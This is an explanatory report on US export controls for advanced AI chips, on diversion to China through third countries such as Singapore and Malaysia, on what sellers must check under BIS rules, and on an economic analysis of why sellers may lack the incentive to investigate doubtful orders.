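# Supplier compliance incentives and the diversion of AI chips through third countries

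## The chips, the export rules and the chain of sellers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that they would help China modernise its military and extend its surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The firms that sell the chips do much of the everyday checking, because they deal with the buyers.

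An AI chip is a processor whose export the US controls because of how well it can train or run large AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and AMD is its main American rival. Buyers usually receive the chips inside a server, a data-centre computer that typically holds eight of them together with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. The controls cover both the chip and any computer that contains it.

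### From designer to end user

Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it pays a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make the chips it designs. TSMC's customer is Nvidia, and TSMC can make the chips without knowing who will eventually use them.

Nvidia next sells the chip to a server maker. Many of the largest server makers are Taiwanese. In its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the three months to July, Nvidia (2026) attributed $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue to customers headquartered in Taiwan. The server maker builds the machine and sells it to its own customer, which may be a data-centre company or a distributor that resells to one. The data-centre company uses the servers itself or rents out their computing time. The end user is whoever finally uses the chips, not a firm that resells them. A supplier is any firm in the chain that sells controlled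 chips or servers.

Each supplier therefore knows the party it invoices, but has mostly second-hand information about buyers further down the chain. Nvidia calls the firms it invoices "direct customers" and those that buy through them "indirect customers". Cloud companies appear in both groups, since some buy from Nvidia and some from a server maker. In its report for the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia said it had estimated its revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and warned that the true amounts might differ. The estimates included two customers that each accounted for a tenth or more of its sales. Nvidia presumably knows much less about a small data-centre company two or three sales down the chain, unless it asks.

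The supplier that makes the final sale is better placed to know who bought the chips and where they went. It holds the contract, payment details and delivery address, and its engineers may have installed the servers. Firms further up the chain depend on the information it passes on.

Besides checking invoices, a designer can learn about buyers by certifying them. Nvidia certifies cloud companies as partners, and it can examine a company before certifying it even if that company buys its servers elsewhere. People disagree about how far down the chain a designer's responsibility extends. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Huang said he could not be held accountable for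 which companies his customers sold to. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thinks the hearings pointed to a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia.

Most of the trade is with buyers whose identity nobody doubts. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the giant cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises. Revenue from this group had nearly tripled in a year, and the group probably includes most of the buyers whose identity a supplier would have to check.

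### What the rules cover

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular export. For some destinations BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. For others it presumes approval or decides case by case.

US jurisdiction still applies to a chip after it has left the United States, and it also covers chips made abroad with US technology. An American agency can therefore regulate a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan and a Taiwanese firm put into a server. Sending such a server from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and handing it to a different user within the same country is an in-country transfer. Either may need a licence, as a shipment from the United States may.

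BIS also keeps an Entity List of parties, in any country, to whom nobody may send US goods without a licence. Diversion means illegally moving goods to a user or country other than the one declared. If a supplier ships servers to a declared user in Malaysia and the buyer then sends them on to China without a licence, the buyer has diverted them, and Malaysia is the transit country.

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a score called total processing performance. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The H200, the best-known chip of Nvidia's previous generation, scores a little under 16,000.

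### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created new control categories for advanced chips and for computers containing them, and began to require a licence to send them to China. A Chinese company could still avoid the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in another country and buying there. A year later BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. It extended the licence requirement to any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS presumed that it would deny licences for sales to these firms. The rule also extended the requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where BIS presumed approval for buyers without such a parent.

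The extension to Chinese-headquartered firms does not cover sales inside the United States, because they are not exports. McGuire points out that suppliers need no licence to sell AI chips to Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with conditions that varied by country. Exporters had 120 days to comply. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says it was unclear in the meantime which parts of the old rule still applied.

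Policy on direct sales to China changed direction more than once over the same period. Nvidia had been selling Chinese customers the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, before the requirement applied, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. That August the government granted some H20 licences, under which Nvidia reported sales of only about $60 million.

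BIS then opened the door to something considerably stronger. Under a rule of 15 January 2026 in the Federal Register (2026), it decides case by case, no longer with a presumption of denial, on applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to users in China. The chip must score below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

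- the sale will not delay any order from a US customer;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers, to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sample, before it leaves.

The concession applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports from third countries, and for Chinese-headquartered firms that want the chips for a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

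Few chips seem to have reached China under licence. The US government licensed the sale of small quantities of H200s to named Chinese customers in February 2026, but Beijing restricted the purchases, and in August Nvidia reported that it had been unable to sell everything its licences covered. The company's November forecast included no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres.

At the start of December 2026, a supplier may apply to sell China an H200 or anything weaker, but can expect a refusal for Nvidia's current Blackwell and Rubin generations. The restrictions on those newer chips are BIS regulations, which the executive branch can change without Congress. McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The bill would write the restrictions on Blackwell into law for at least 18 months.

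### Why Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence

The 2023 rule required licences for exports to China, the other embargoed states, and countries that BIS had grouped together over concerns about national security or missile technology. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of these groups. If a company was headquartered in one of these four countries and had no parent in China, a supplier could generally ship it the most powerful chips on the market without asking BIS.

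A supplier still needed a licence if the buyer was on the Entity List, or if it knew that the chips would go on to China, but the supplier had to establish those facts itself. If a sale needs a licence, officials see the buyer's name before the goods move and can refuse it, but otherwise the supplier's judgement may be the only review before shipment.

This made a lot depend on where a company had its headquarters, which a buyer can arrange on paper. A shell company, a firm with little or no real business that serves to hide who is buying, can register in Singapore as easily as a genuine one. McGuire argues that suppliers sent billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, because it was Singaporean on paper. Investigators have not yet reached a finding on what Nvidia knew about the company.

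The AI Diffusion Rule would have closed this route if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had enforced it. Instead, the exemption lasted until 19 November 2026. On that date BIS imposed a licence requirement for the four countries and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. It made an exception for US-headquartered companies. Nearly all the shipments now in dispute took place while the exemption was in force.

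### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, from the data site Bullfincher. Only the United States ranked higher, and China accounted for $17.1 billion. Readers of Nvidia's accounts could easily have concluded that an improbable number of chips were going to Singapore.

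The figure reflected where Nvidia sent its invoices, because the company at that time sorted its revenue by billing location. Nvidia stated in its filings that the revenue might come from indirect customers elsewhere. In a legitimate sale, for example, a multinational server maker may run its purchasing for all of Asia from an office in Singapore. Nvidia bills that office, while the chips go from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico and on to a data centre in Texas without passing through Singapore.

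Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, said in February 2025 that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, as TrendForce reported in *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). His government had an interest in a low figure, but Nvidia's description of how it assigns revenue to countries makes a large gap between billing and delivery plausible. The statement still leaves room for diversion. One per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year was about $1.3 billion, enough to buy many servers, and the delivery figure doesn't cover goods billed in Singapore but sent to Malaysia.

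Since the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia has instead sorted revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer. *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (The Energy Mag, 2026) makes the understandable mistake of describing the old basis as "shipping destination". The new tables do not list Singapore separately. In the quarter to July 2026, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for $1.3 billion. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $7.9 billion. That figure covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips, and counts Chinese-headquartered buyers wherever they take delivery. Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may both differ from the headquarters it reports. An outsider therefore cannot work out from either the old tables or the new ones how many AI chips went to Singapore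 or China.

The order files, shipping papers and installation reports of individual suppliers could answer that. BIS can demand such records, but it has to know which ones to ask for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the chip controls rely on someone being able to verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. In practice, this work has mostly fallen to the supplier, which is legally responsible for a buyer's diversion only if it knew or had strong reason to know of it. The supplier also holds the customer file and earns the revenue, which raises the question of whether it has enough reason to look closely at an order it would like to fill.

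## What a seller must know and check before shipping

A seller of AI chips has to obtain any licence the sale needs, look into signs that something is wrong with the order, and stop the sale if it learns that a violation will follow. It does not have to guarantee what the buyer will do with the chips. Its liability depends on which duty it breached and, for some duties, on what it knew at the time.

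### Three tests of liability

Under strict liability, BIS can impose a civil penalty on a seller that ships without a required licence, even if the seller made an honest mistake. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million for shipping sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List without the required licences. In the announcement in BIS's *News and Updates*, an official said Bosch could have avoided the violations with more vigilance. BIS did not have to show that anyone at the company knew the shipments were illegal.

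The seller is better protected if its own shipment was lawful and the buyer diverted the goods afterwards. If a server maker sold to a genuine Malaysian company in 2025 and that company later sent the servers to China, the server maker is liable only if it went ahead with "knowledge" that this would happen. BIS says that the ban on proceeding with a transaction despite knowing of a violation is one of the rules that depend on the seller's state of mind.

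To secure a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully (NYU Compliance & Enforcement blog), which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A salesman who helps a buyer invent a delivery address is an obvious candidate for prosecution. A seller who strongly suspected diversion and shipped anyway may face only a civil penalty.

### What counts as knowledge

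BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the export regulations, defines knowledge of a circumstance to include being sure or nearly sure of it, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they had or wilfully avoided learning them. A sales manager who reads an email about onward shipment to Shenzhen and deletes it has knowledge, and one who expects such an email and tells the staff not to open it probably does too.

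The definition puts no figure on "high probability", and it does not obviously cover a seller who was merely careless. A company where nobody thought to look up the buyer's address has neither disregarded a fact nor wilfully avoided one. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a stricter test, which would have added a "reasonable person" standard and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". BIS could then presumably have proved knowledge by showing what a sensible seller would have realised. The text in force in August 2026 still had the old wording.

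A red flag is a sign that an order may be meant for a forbidden user or place. Under BIS's general "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller may rely on what the customer says, and repeat it in export documents, unless there is a red flag. The seller must then verify the customer's account by inquiring into the end use, the end user and the final destination. In a rule for chip manufacturers, BIS (2025) says that a seller who cannot resolve the matter should ask it for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. A seller who carelessly overlooks a red flag has therefore failed in a duty, though BIS may still have to prove knowledge if the buyer diverts the goods.

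Deliberate ignorance is no defence. BIS tells firms not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. Its example is a company that instructs its sales force to tell potential customers not to discuss where the product is going. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty.

### What BIS asks sellers of AI chips to check

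BIS has expanded its general guidance several times since 2024. In December of that year it added eight red flags to the official list, as part of a rule mainly about chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also added more Chinese firms to the Entity List. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) reminds exporters that they must keep reviewing their transactions for red flags while the agency identifies further firms, so a seller must still check for red flags even if the buyer is not on the Entity List.

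The most specific advice on AI chips is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that May. It contains eleven red flags, among them:

- The buyer has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- The buyer's address is a home, a virtual office or a shipping company, or is close to that of a party on a US government blacklist.
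- The seller cannot find out where the servers will go, or whether the buyer's ultimate parent is in China.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers.
- The buyer rents out computing time and cannot confirm that its own users are not headquartered in China.

Two other red flags on the list are that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, and that it received some but bought many more afterwards. Demand for AI chips has grown so much since 2022 that nearly every large customer must fit one description or the other. A seller who took the list literally would have to inquire about almost every order, including those from the giant American cloud companies. In practice, sellers have to decide for themselves which red flags matter.

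BIS also listed seven steps for sellers, especially when dealing with new customers outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should find out when the company was founded, who owns it and whether its line of business fits the order. The seller should also tell the customer that the goods need a licence for certain destinations, and obtain a signed certificate that names the end user and the intended use. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the centre has the necessary infrastructure. BIS calls visiting the site, or paying an independent auditor to do so, a best practice. Data centres with more than 10 megawatts for AI servers, enough for roughly a thousand servers at about 10 kilowatts each, deserve extra scrutiny.

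BIS wrote most of this as advice, so skipping a recommended step is not in itself a violation. But a seller who had the list, saw one of its stronger warning signs and shipped anyway will find it hard to deny an awareness of high probability. The title of Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* suggests that the law firm expected BIS to make that argument.

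In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved an older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms in third countries to a different part of the regulations, so some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement covered servers as well as bare chips. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026), a note for the law firm Crowell & Moring, advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever the customers operate. A seller who shipped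 to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country before the guidance, for example in January 2026, could argue in court that it misunderstood the rule and did not act wilfully.

The requirement's move within the regulations may also have changed whether a seller is liable when a buyer hides a Chinese parent. From 2023 the requirement was one of BIS's end-user controls, which generally apply only if the seller has knowledge. In January 2025 BIS moved it, for the most powerful chips, to the part that sets licence requirements by product and destination, where knowledge is not normally a condition. On a strict reading, a seller deceived by a shell company since then has itself made an unlicensed export and is liable however careful it was, though BIS might decide not to penalise a seller who had checked properly.

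Until November 2026, a seller had much less reason to ask who would use the chips over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could legally rent AI chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. An exception applied if the seller knew that the cloud company would train models for Chinese firms and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

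The November rule requires a licence if the seller knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips in 95 servers. The definition of knowledge is unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legality of earlier data centres with Chinese users contestable, so sellers may also face disputes over past sales.

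### One order, from the factory to the data centre

Suppose in early 2026 a Singapore cloud company orders 200 Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. The company has no Chinese parent and is not on the Entity List, so the sale needs no licence. But the company secretly plans to send the servers to China after a few months.

TSMC, which makes the chips for Nvidia, has to establish who designed them but has no reason to ask about a cloud company in Singapore.

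Nvidia sells the chips to a Taiwanese server maker. It must check that firm's ownership and follow up any red flags, but it does not ordinarily have to trace each finished server to its user. But if it learns from any source, such as its certification staff, that the cloud company plans to ship to China, Nvidia cannot lawfully supply chips for the order, even through the server maker. Huang's statement to the Senate that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to is therefore roughly right if Nvidia had no sign of trouble, but wrong if it knew about a planned diversion. Much of the dispute over Megaspeed is about which of these was the case.

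The server maker has the most to do, because it sells to the cloud company directly. It should look up when the company was founded and who owns it, and obtain the end-user certificate. It should also ask the Malaysian data centre to confirm that the company is a tenant and that the site can supply about 2 megawatts of power, plus cooling, for 200 servers. If the answers are consistent and no red flags remain, the server maker may rely on them and ship. If the data centre has never heard of the company, the server maker must hold the order until it has an explanation.

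The server maker may also sell to the cloud company through a distributor, which is then the seller who deals with the end user and has the same duties. BIS recommends that the server maker get the distributor to promise to follow the export rules and pass them on to its customers. BIS does not require the server maker to audit whether the distributor has kept that promise.

Once the cloud company sends the servers to China, it has made a re-export without a licence, and very likely committed a crime.

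Once the servers are delivered, the server maker's duty has mostly ended. BIS recommends site visits, but its guidance does not generally require the server maker to go back and count the servers. Choosing not to go back is probably not self-blinding either, because self-blinding means cutting off information that would have arrived anyway. If an engineer visits to repair a machine and finds empty racks, the server maker has a serious red flag to resolve before it fills the customer's next order.

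The November rule would require a licence for the same order today, but BIS too would have to find out whether the company was telling the truth.

### The foundry rule, a reversed burden of proof

BIS no longer relies on the customer's word when the supplier is a foundry, a contract chipmaker such as TSMC. Since January 2025, foundries have had to treat any advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip until they can show otherwise.

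BIS first tried a red flag, telling foundries from October 2023 to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer said about its performance. In the 2025 rule, BIS explained why this had not been enough. The red flag did not cover chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which could still exceed the control threshold. A contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even a foundry that analysed it could find it hard to work out the chip's performance. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

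BIS therefore based the presumption on facts the foundry can check. The presumption covers logic chips made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced processes. The foundry knows its own process and can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

Such a chip needs a licence for any destination unless the foundry can overcome the presumption. The foundry can do so if BIS has approved the designer, if the designer is "authorized", or if a packaging company that BIS trusts verifies the chip's technical details. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China, and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. This status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for full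 approval, and BIS (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that the new checks and reports add to the foundry's existing duties.

Previously, an unknown designer could describe its chip as harmless, and BIS had to find out if that was false. Now the foundry needs evidence that the chip is harmless before it can ship it without a licence.

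It is hard to say how well this has worked. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained in a letter to BIS that the agency's announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether foundries still had to follow the foundry rule. McGuire says the government was not fully enforcing restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. He says the November 2026 rule restored those restrictions. The rule also removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are based, or have a parent company, in a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

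The presumption would be harder to apply to servers. It depends on a property that a foundry can measure, but a server maker cannot tell from a server who will eventually use it. A similar presumption for server sales would need other evidence that a seller could check, such as a list of BIS-approved buyers.

### Chinese-owned firms inside the United States

Suppliers can sell AI chips to Aivres, Inspur's US affiliate, without a licence because BIS applies its licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to "all destinations outside the United States". Selling the same chips to an Inspur subsidiary in Malaysia would require a licence.

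The seller still has some duties. BIS's red flags of May 2025 apply to domestic as well as foreign customers, and nobody may sell to Aivres knowing that it will export the chips illegally. But until 19 November 2026, Aivres could legally ship servers containing the chips, without a licence, to a Singapore company that had no Chinese parent and was not itself listed. Aivres, which has a Chinese affiliate on the Entity List, was then the exporter and so was responsible for checking the buyer. According to McGuire, citing the *New York Times*, Aivres was a primary supplier to Megaspeed.

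The gap was still open on 5 December 2026, according to McGuire. The November rule makes the gap less useful for diversion through Southeast Asia, because Aivres now needs a licence to send AI chips to most buyers in the region. Aivres can still buy the chips in the United States without a licence and resell them there.

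## What a seller gains and risks from a doubtful order

A seller will often face an order that looks odd but that nobody has shown to be illegal. Refusing it means giving up a known profit, while shipping it risks a penalty that may never come. Economists usually analyze such choices by treating breaking the law as a decision like any other, an approach that comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968.

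In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money in another way. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, but their benefits and costs differ. The government can deter them by raising the probability of conviction or the severity of the punishment. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so in theory a government could save on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing them very heavily. Becker cited two studies of serious crime in US states, which found that the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those studies covered crimes such as burglary and car theft, and a company with a legal department may respond differently.

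### Sellers as gatekeepers

Usually the buyer diverts the chips, and the seller only makes the diversion possible. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people in the seller's position, who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. He called this "gatekeeper liability" when they can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to approve a client's false accounts. A chip seller fits this description well. American officials may have no way to reach a buyer in Shenzhen, or a shell company in Singapore that has already closed, but they can reach a Californian company with assets and a reputation.

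According to Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers*, US regulators in other industries now require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties, and to pressure or punish third parties that break the rules. BIS, by contrast, does not require chip suppliers to audit their distributors.

A supplier's refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can go to someone else. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed in 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). All Nvidia chips start with Nvidia, but computer makers stand between it and the data centres, as Huang reminded the Senate (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*). Nvidia is therefore the hardest supplier to avoid but tends to know the least about the buyer, who can easily replace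 the reseller that knows the most.

Chip sellers also have more to lose by refusing than most gatekeepers. An accountant who turns away a dishonest client loses a fee that is usually small compared with the fraud, while a chip seller that refuses a doubtful order loses its whole profit on the sale. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintains that the company complied with the export rules.

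### The calculation

The answer depends on a handful of quantities:

- *V* is the value of the order.
- *m* is the seller's margin, the share of *V* left after the cost of supplying the goods.
- *a* is the share of that margin the seller could recover by selling the goods to another buyer.
- *s* is the chance that the buyer means to divert the goods.
- *p* is the chance that the authorities trace the diversion if it happens.
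- *q* is the chance that they then hold the seller liable.
- *F* is the fine, and *R* is whatever else the seller loses, such as legal costs, customers or its own supply of chips.

Refusing the order costs the seller (1 − *a*)*mV*. Shipping it costs *s* × *p* × *q* × (*F* + *R*) on average. A seller interested only in profit, and indifferent to risk, refuses if the average cost of shipping is higher than the cost of refusing.

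In a hypothetical case, a seller receives an order for $100 million of servers, with a margin of 60%, and has no other buyer. The seller thinks there is a 30% chance that the buyer will divert the servers. The authorities trace one diversion in ten and hold the seller liable in one in five of the cases they trace. A seller held liable loses $300 million in fines and other losses, three times the value of the order. The seller would lose $60 million by refusing the order and an expected $1.8 million by shipping it, so it ships.

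The table shows how far the result moves when one or two of these invented figures change.

| Hypothetical case | Cost of refusing | Expected cost of shipping | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order as described | $60m | $1.8m | Ship |
| Authorities always hold the seller liable once they trace a diversion (*q* = 1) | $60m | $9m | Ship |
| They also trace nine diversions in ten (*q* = 1, *p* = 0.9) | $60m | $81m | Refuse |
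| As described, but with a margin of 10% (*m* = 0.1) | $10m | $1.8m | Ship |
| As described, but the seller can recover 98% of its margin elsewhere (*a* = 0.98) | $1.2m | $1.8m | Refuse |

Holding the seller liable for every traced diversion would not change its decision to ship, because nine in ten diversions would still go untraced. Tracing 90% of diversions would not change it either if the seller were still held liable in only one traced case in five, because the average cost of shipping would be $16.2 million, too little to deter it. Deterring the seller takes both changes together. Becker's other option, a heavier punishment, would have to cost the seller more than $10 billion on a $100 million order, and few sellers could pay that.

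A margin of 60% is plausible for a chip designer. Nvidia's gross margin in the quarter to October 2026 was 74.8%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Gross margin excludes research and office costs, but one more order hardly changes those, so it is roughly the right figure here. Server makers and resellers generally earn much lower margins, which should make them easier to deter. A seller with a 10% margin who was sure to be liable would refuse the order even if the authorities traced only one diversion in five.

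The formula probably understates the risk in one respect, because it counts *R* only if the authorities hold the seller liable. A company can suffer as soon as the story becomes public. No authority has found Nvidia liable over Megaspeed, but Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing. If $100 million of the $300 million followed from the tracing alone, the expected cost of shipping would rise from $1.8 million to $4.2 million, still far below $60 million.

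The formula also leaves out the risk of prison and the manager's conscience. Many managers would never knowingly help arm a foreign military, whatever the margin. But both restraints are weaker when an order is only doubtful, because an honest manager can then choose to believe the customer.

### Why it can pay not to check

Suppose the seller in the original example had a free check that always revealed whether a buyer meant to divert the goods. The seller would lose money by refusing the bad orders it found. Each refusal would give up $60 million of margin and save $6 million, the expected penalty when the buyer is certain to divert (0.1 × 0.2 × $300 million).

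The seller could also discover that an order is bad and ship it anyway, but then it would have the knowledge that makes it liable. If *q* rose from 0.2 to 1, the expected penalty would rise from $6 million to $30 million, and the managers involved could go to prison. Either way, the seller is better off by at least $24 million for each bad order if it doesn't look.

A red flag that only makes diversion seem more likely does little to change this. Even if the seller is certain that the buyer will divert the servers, shipping costs it only $6 million as long as *q* stays at 0.2. Red flags matter to this seller mainly because they make ignorance harder to plead, which raises *q*.

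BIS warns sellers against self-blinding to remove this advantage of ignorance. But a seller that asks the standard questions, files the plausible answers it receives and never visits the data centre may still be complying with that warning.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. Even if true, this would not settle the legal question, because a company can be aware of a high probability of diversion without quite believing in it. It also doesn't show how hard Nvidia looked. Huang did say that the company has a global team that evaluates potential sales and looks for red flags, and that it has created the positions of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

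In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) identified a related problem with companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. If a company investigates its staff, it deters some of them, which reduces its expected fines. But it also produces evidence of the remaining crimes, which the government may obtain and use to fine the company. The expected fines from this evidence can exceed those avoided through deterrence.

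Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example in which monitoring increases the fines a company expects to pay. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring, so it will not monitor. A larger fine gives it even more reason not to. If the company profits from the misconduct, monitoring also costs it the profit on the two offences it prevents.

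Much of this also applies to chip sellers, though they have to worry about customers as well as employees. A server maker that sends engineers to count a customer's machines may deter that customer from moving them. But the count also produces a report that BIS can demand, and each empty rack in the report is evidence that the company sold to a diverter. Lost profit is, if anything, a bigger obstacle in this trade because the orders are so large.

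Arlen and Kraakman would solve the monitoring problem by making liability depend on whether the company has done its duty. In their example, the fine is twice the cost of monitoring. A company that does not monitor expects to pay one fine, while one that monitors properly pays only for the monitoring, whatever its employees do, so the company monitors. Under the knowledge standard in export law, by contrast, a seller can escape liability by not knowing about a problem, whether or not it looked for one. A seller that looked carefully, found a problem and misjudged it may therefore be worse off than one that never found it.

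Arlen and Kraakman do not think a duty is best for everything, though. Officials have to decide what proper monitoring is, and if they set the standard too low, companies will do too little. Strict liability works better for what they call preventive measures, which make misconduct harder without making the company itself more likely to be punished. A company knows better than any official which of these would work in its own business. For a chip seller, looking up a buyer's owners before the sale is mostly prevention, and counting the servers afterwards is mostly policing. Strict liability for sales to hidden Chinese subsidiaries, if BIS enforces it, should therefore encourage ownership checks more than server counts. The encouragement might still be too weak, because with *q* = 1, the perfect free check in the example saves $30 million for each bad order and costs $60 million.

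Their preferred rule combines the two. A company faces a high penalty, with a large reduction if it has monitored, investigated and reported. A company that has done all three still pays the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that on average it bears the full cost of its business. If only one diversion in fifty led to a penalty, this reduced fine would be fifty times the harm, and a company might be unable to pay it.

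### Sellers too poor to pay

Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a fine cannot take more than the offender has, so someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

A hypothetical reseller with assets of $5 million that handles the $100 million order at a 10% margin stands to make $10 million. It can in effect lose only its $5 million, not the threatened $300 million, so with the original chances of tracing and liability, shipping costs it an expected $30,000. Even if the authorities traced and punished every diversion, a reseller that was certain its buyer meant to divert the chips would lose $5 million to make $10 million, provided that its owners took the profit out before the authorities fined it. A shell company set up for a single deal has even less money to lose and no reputation to protect.

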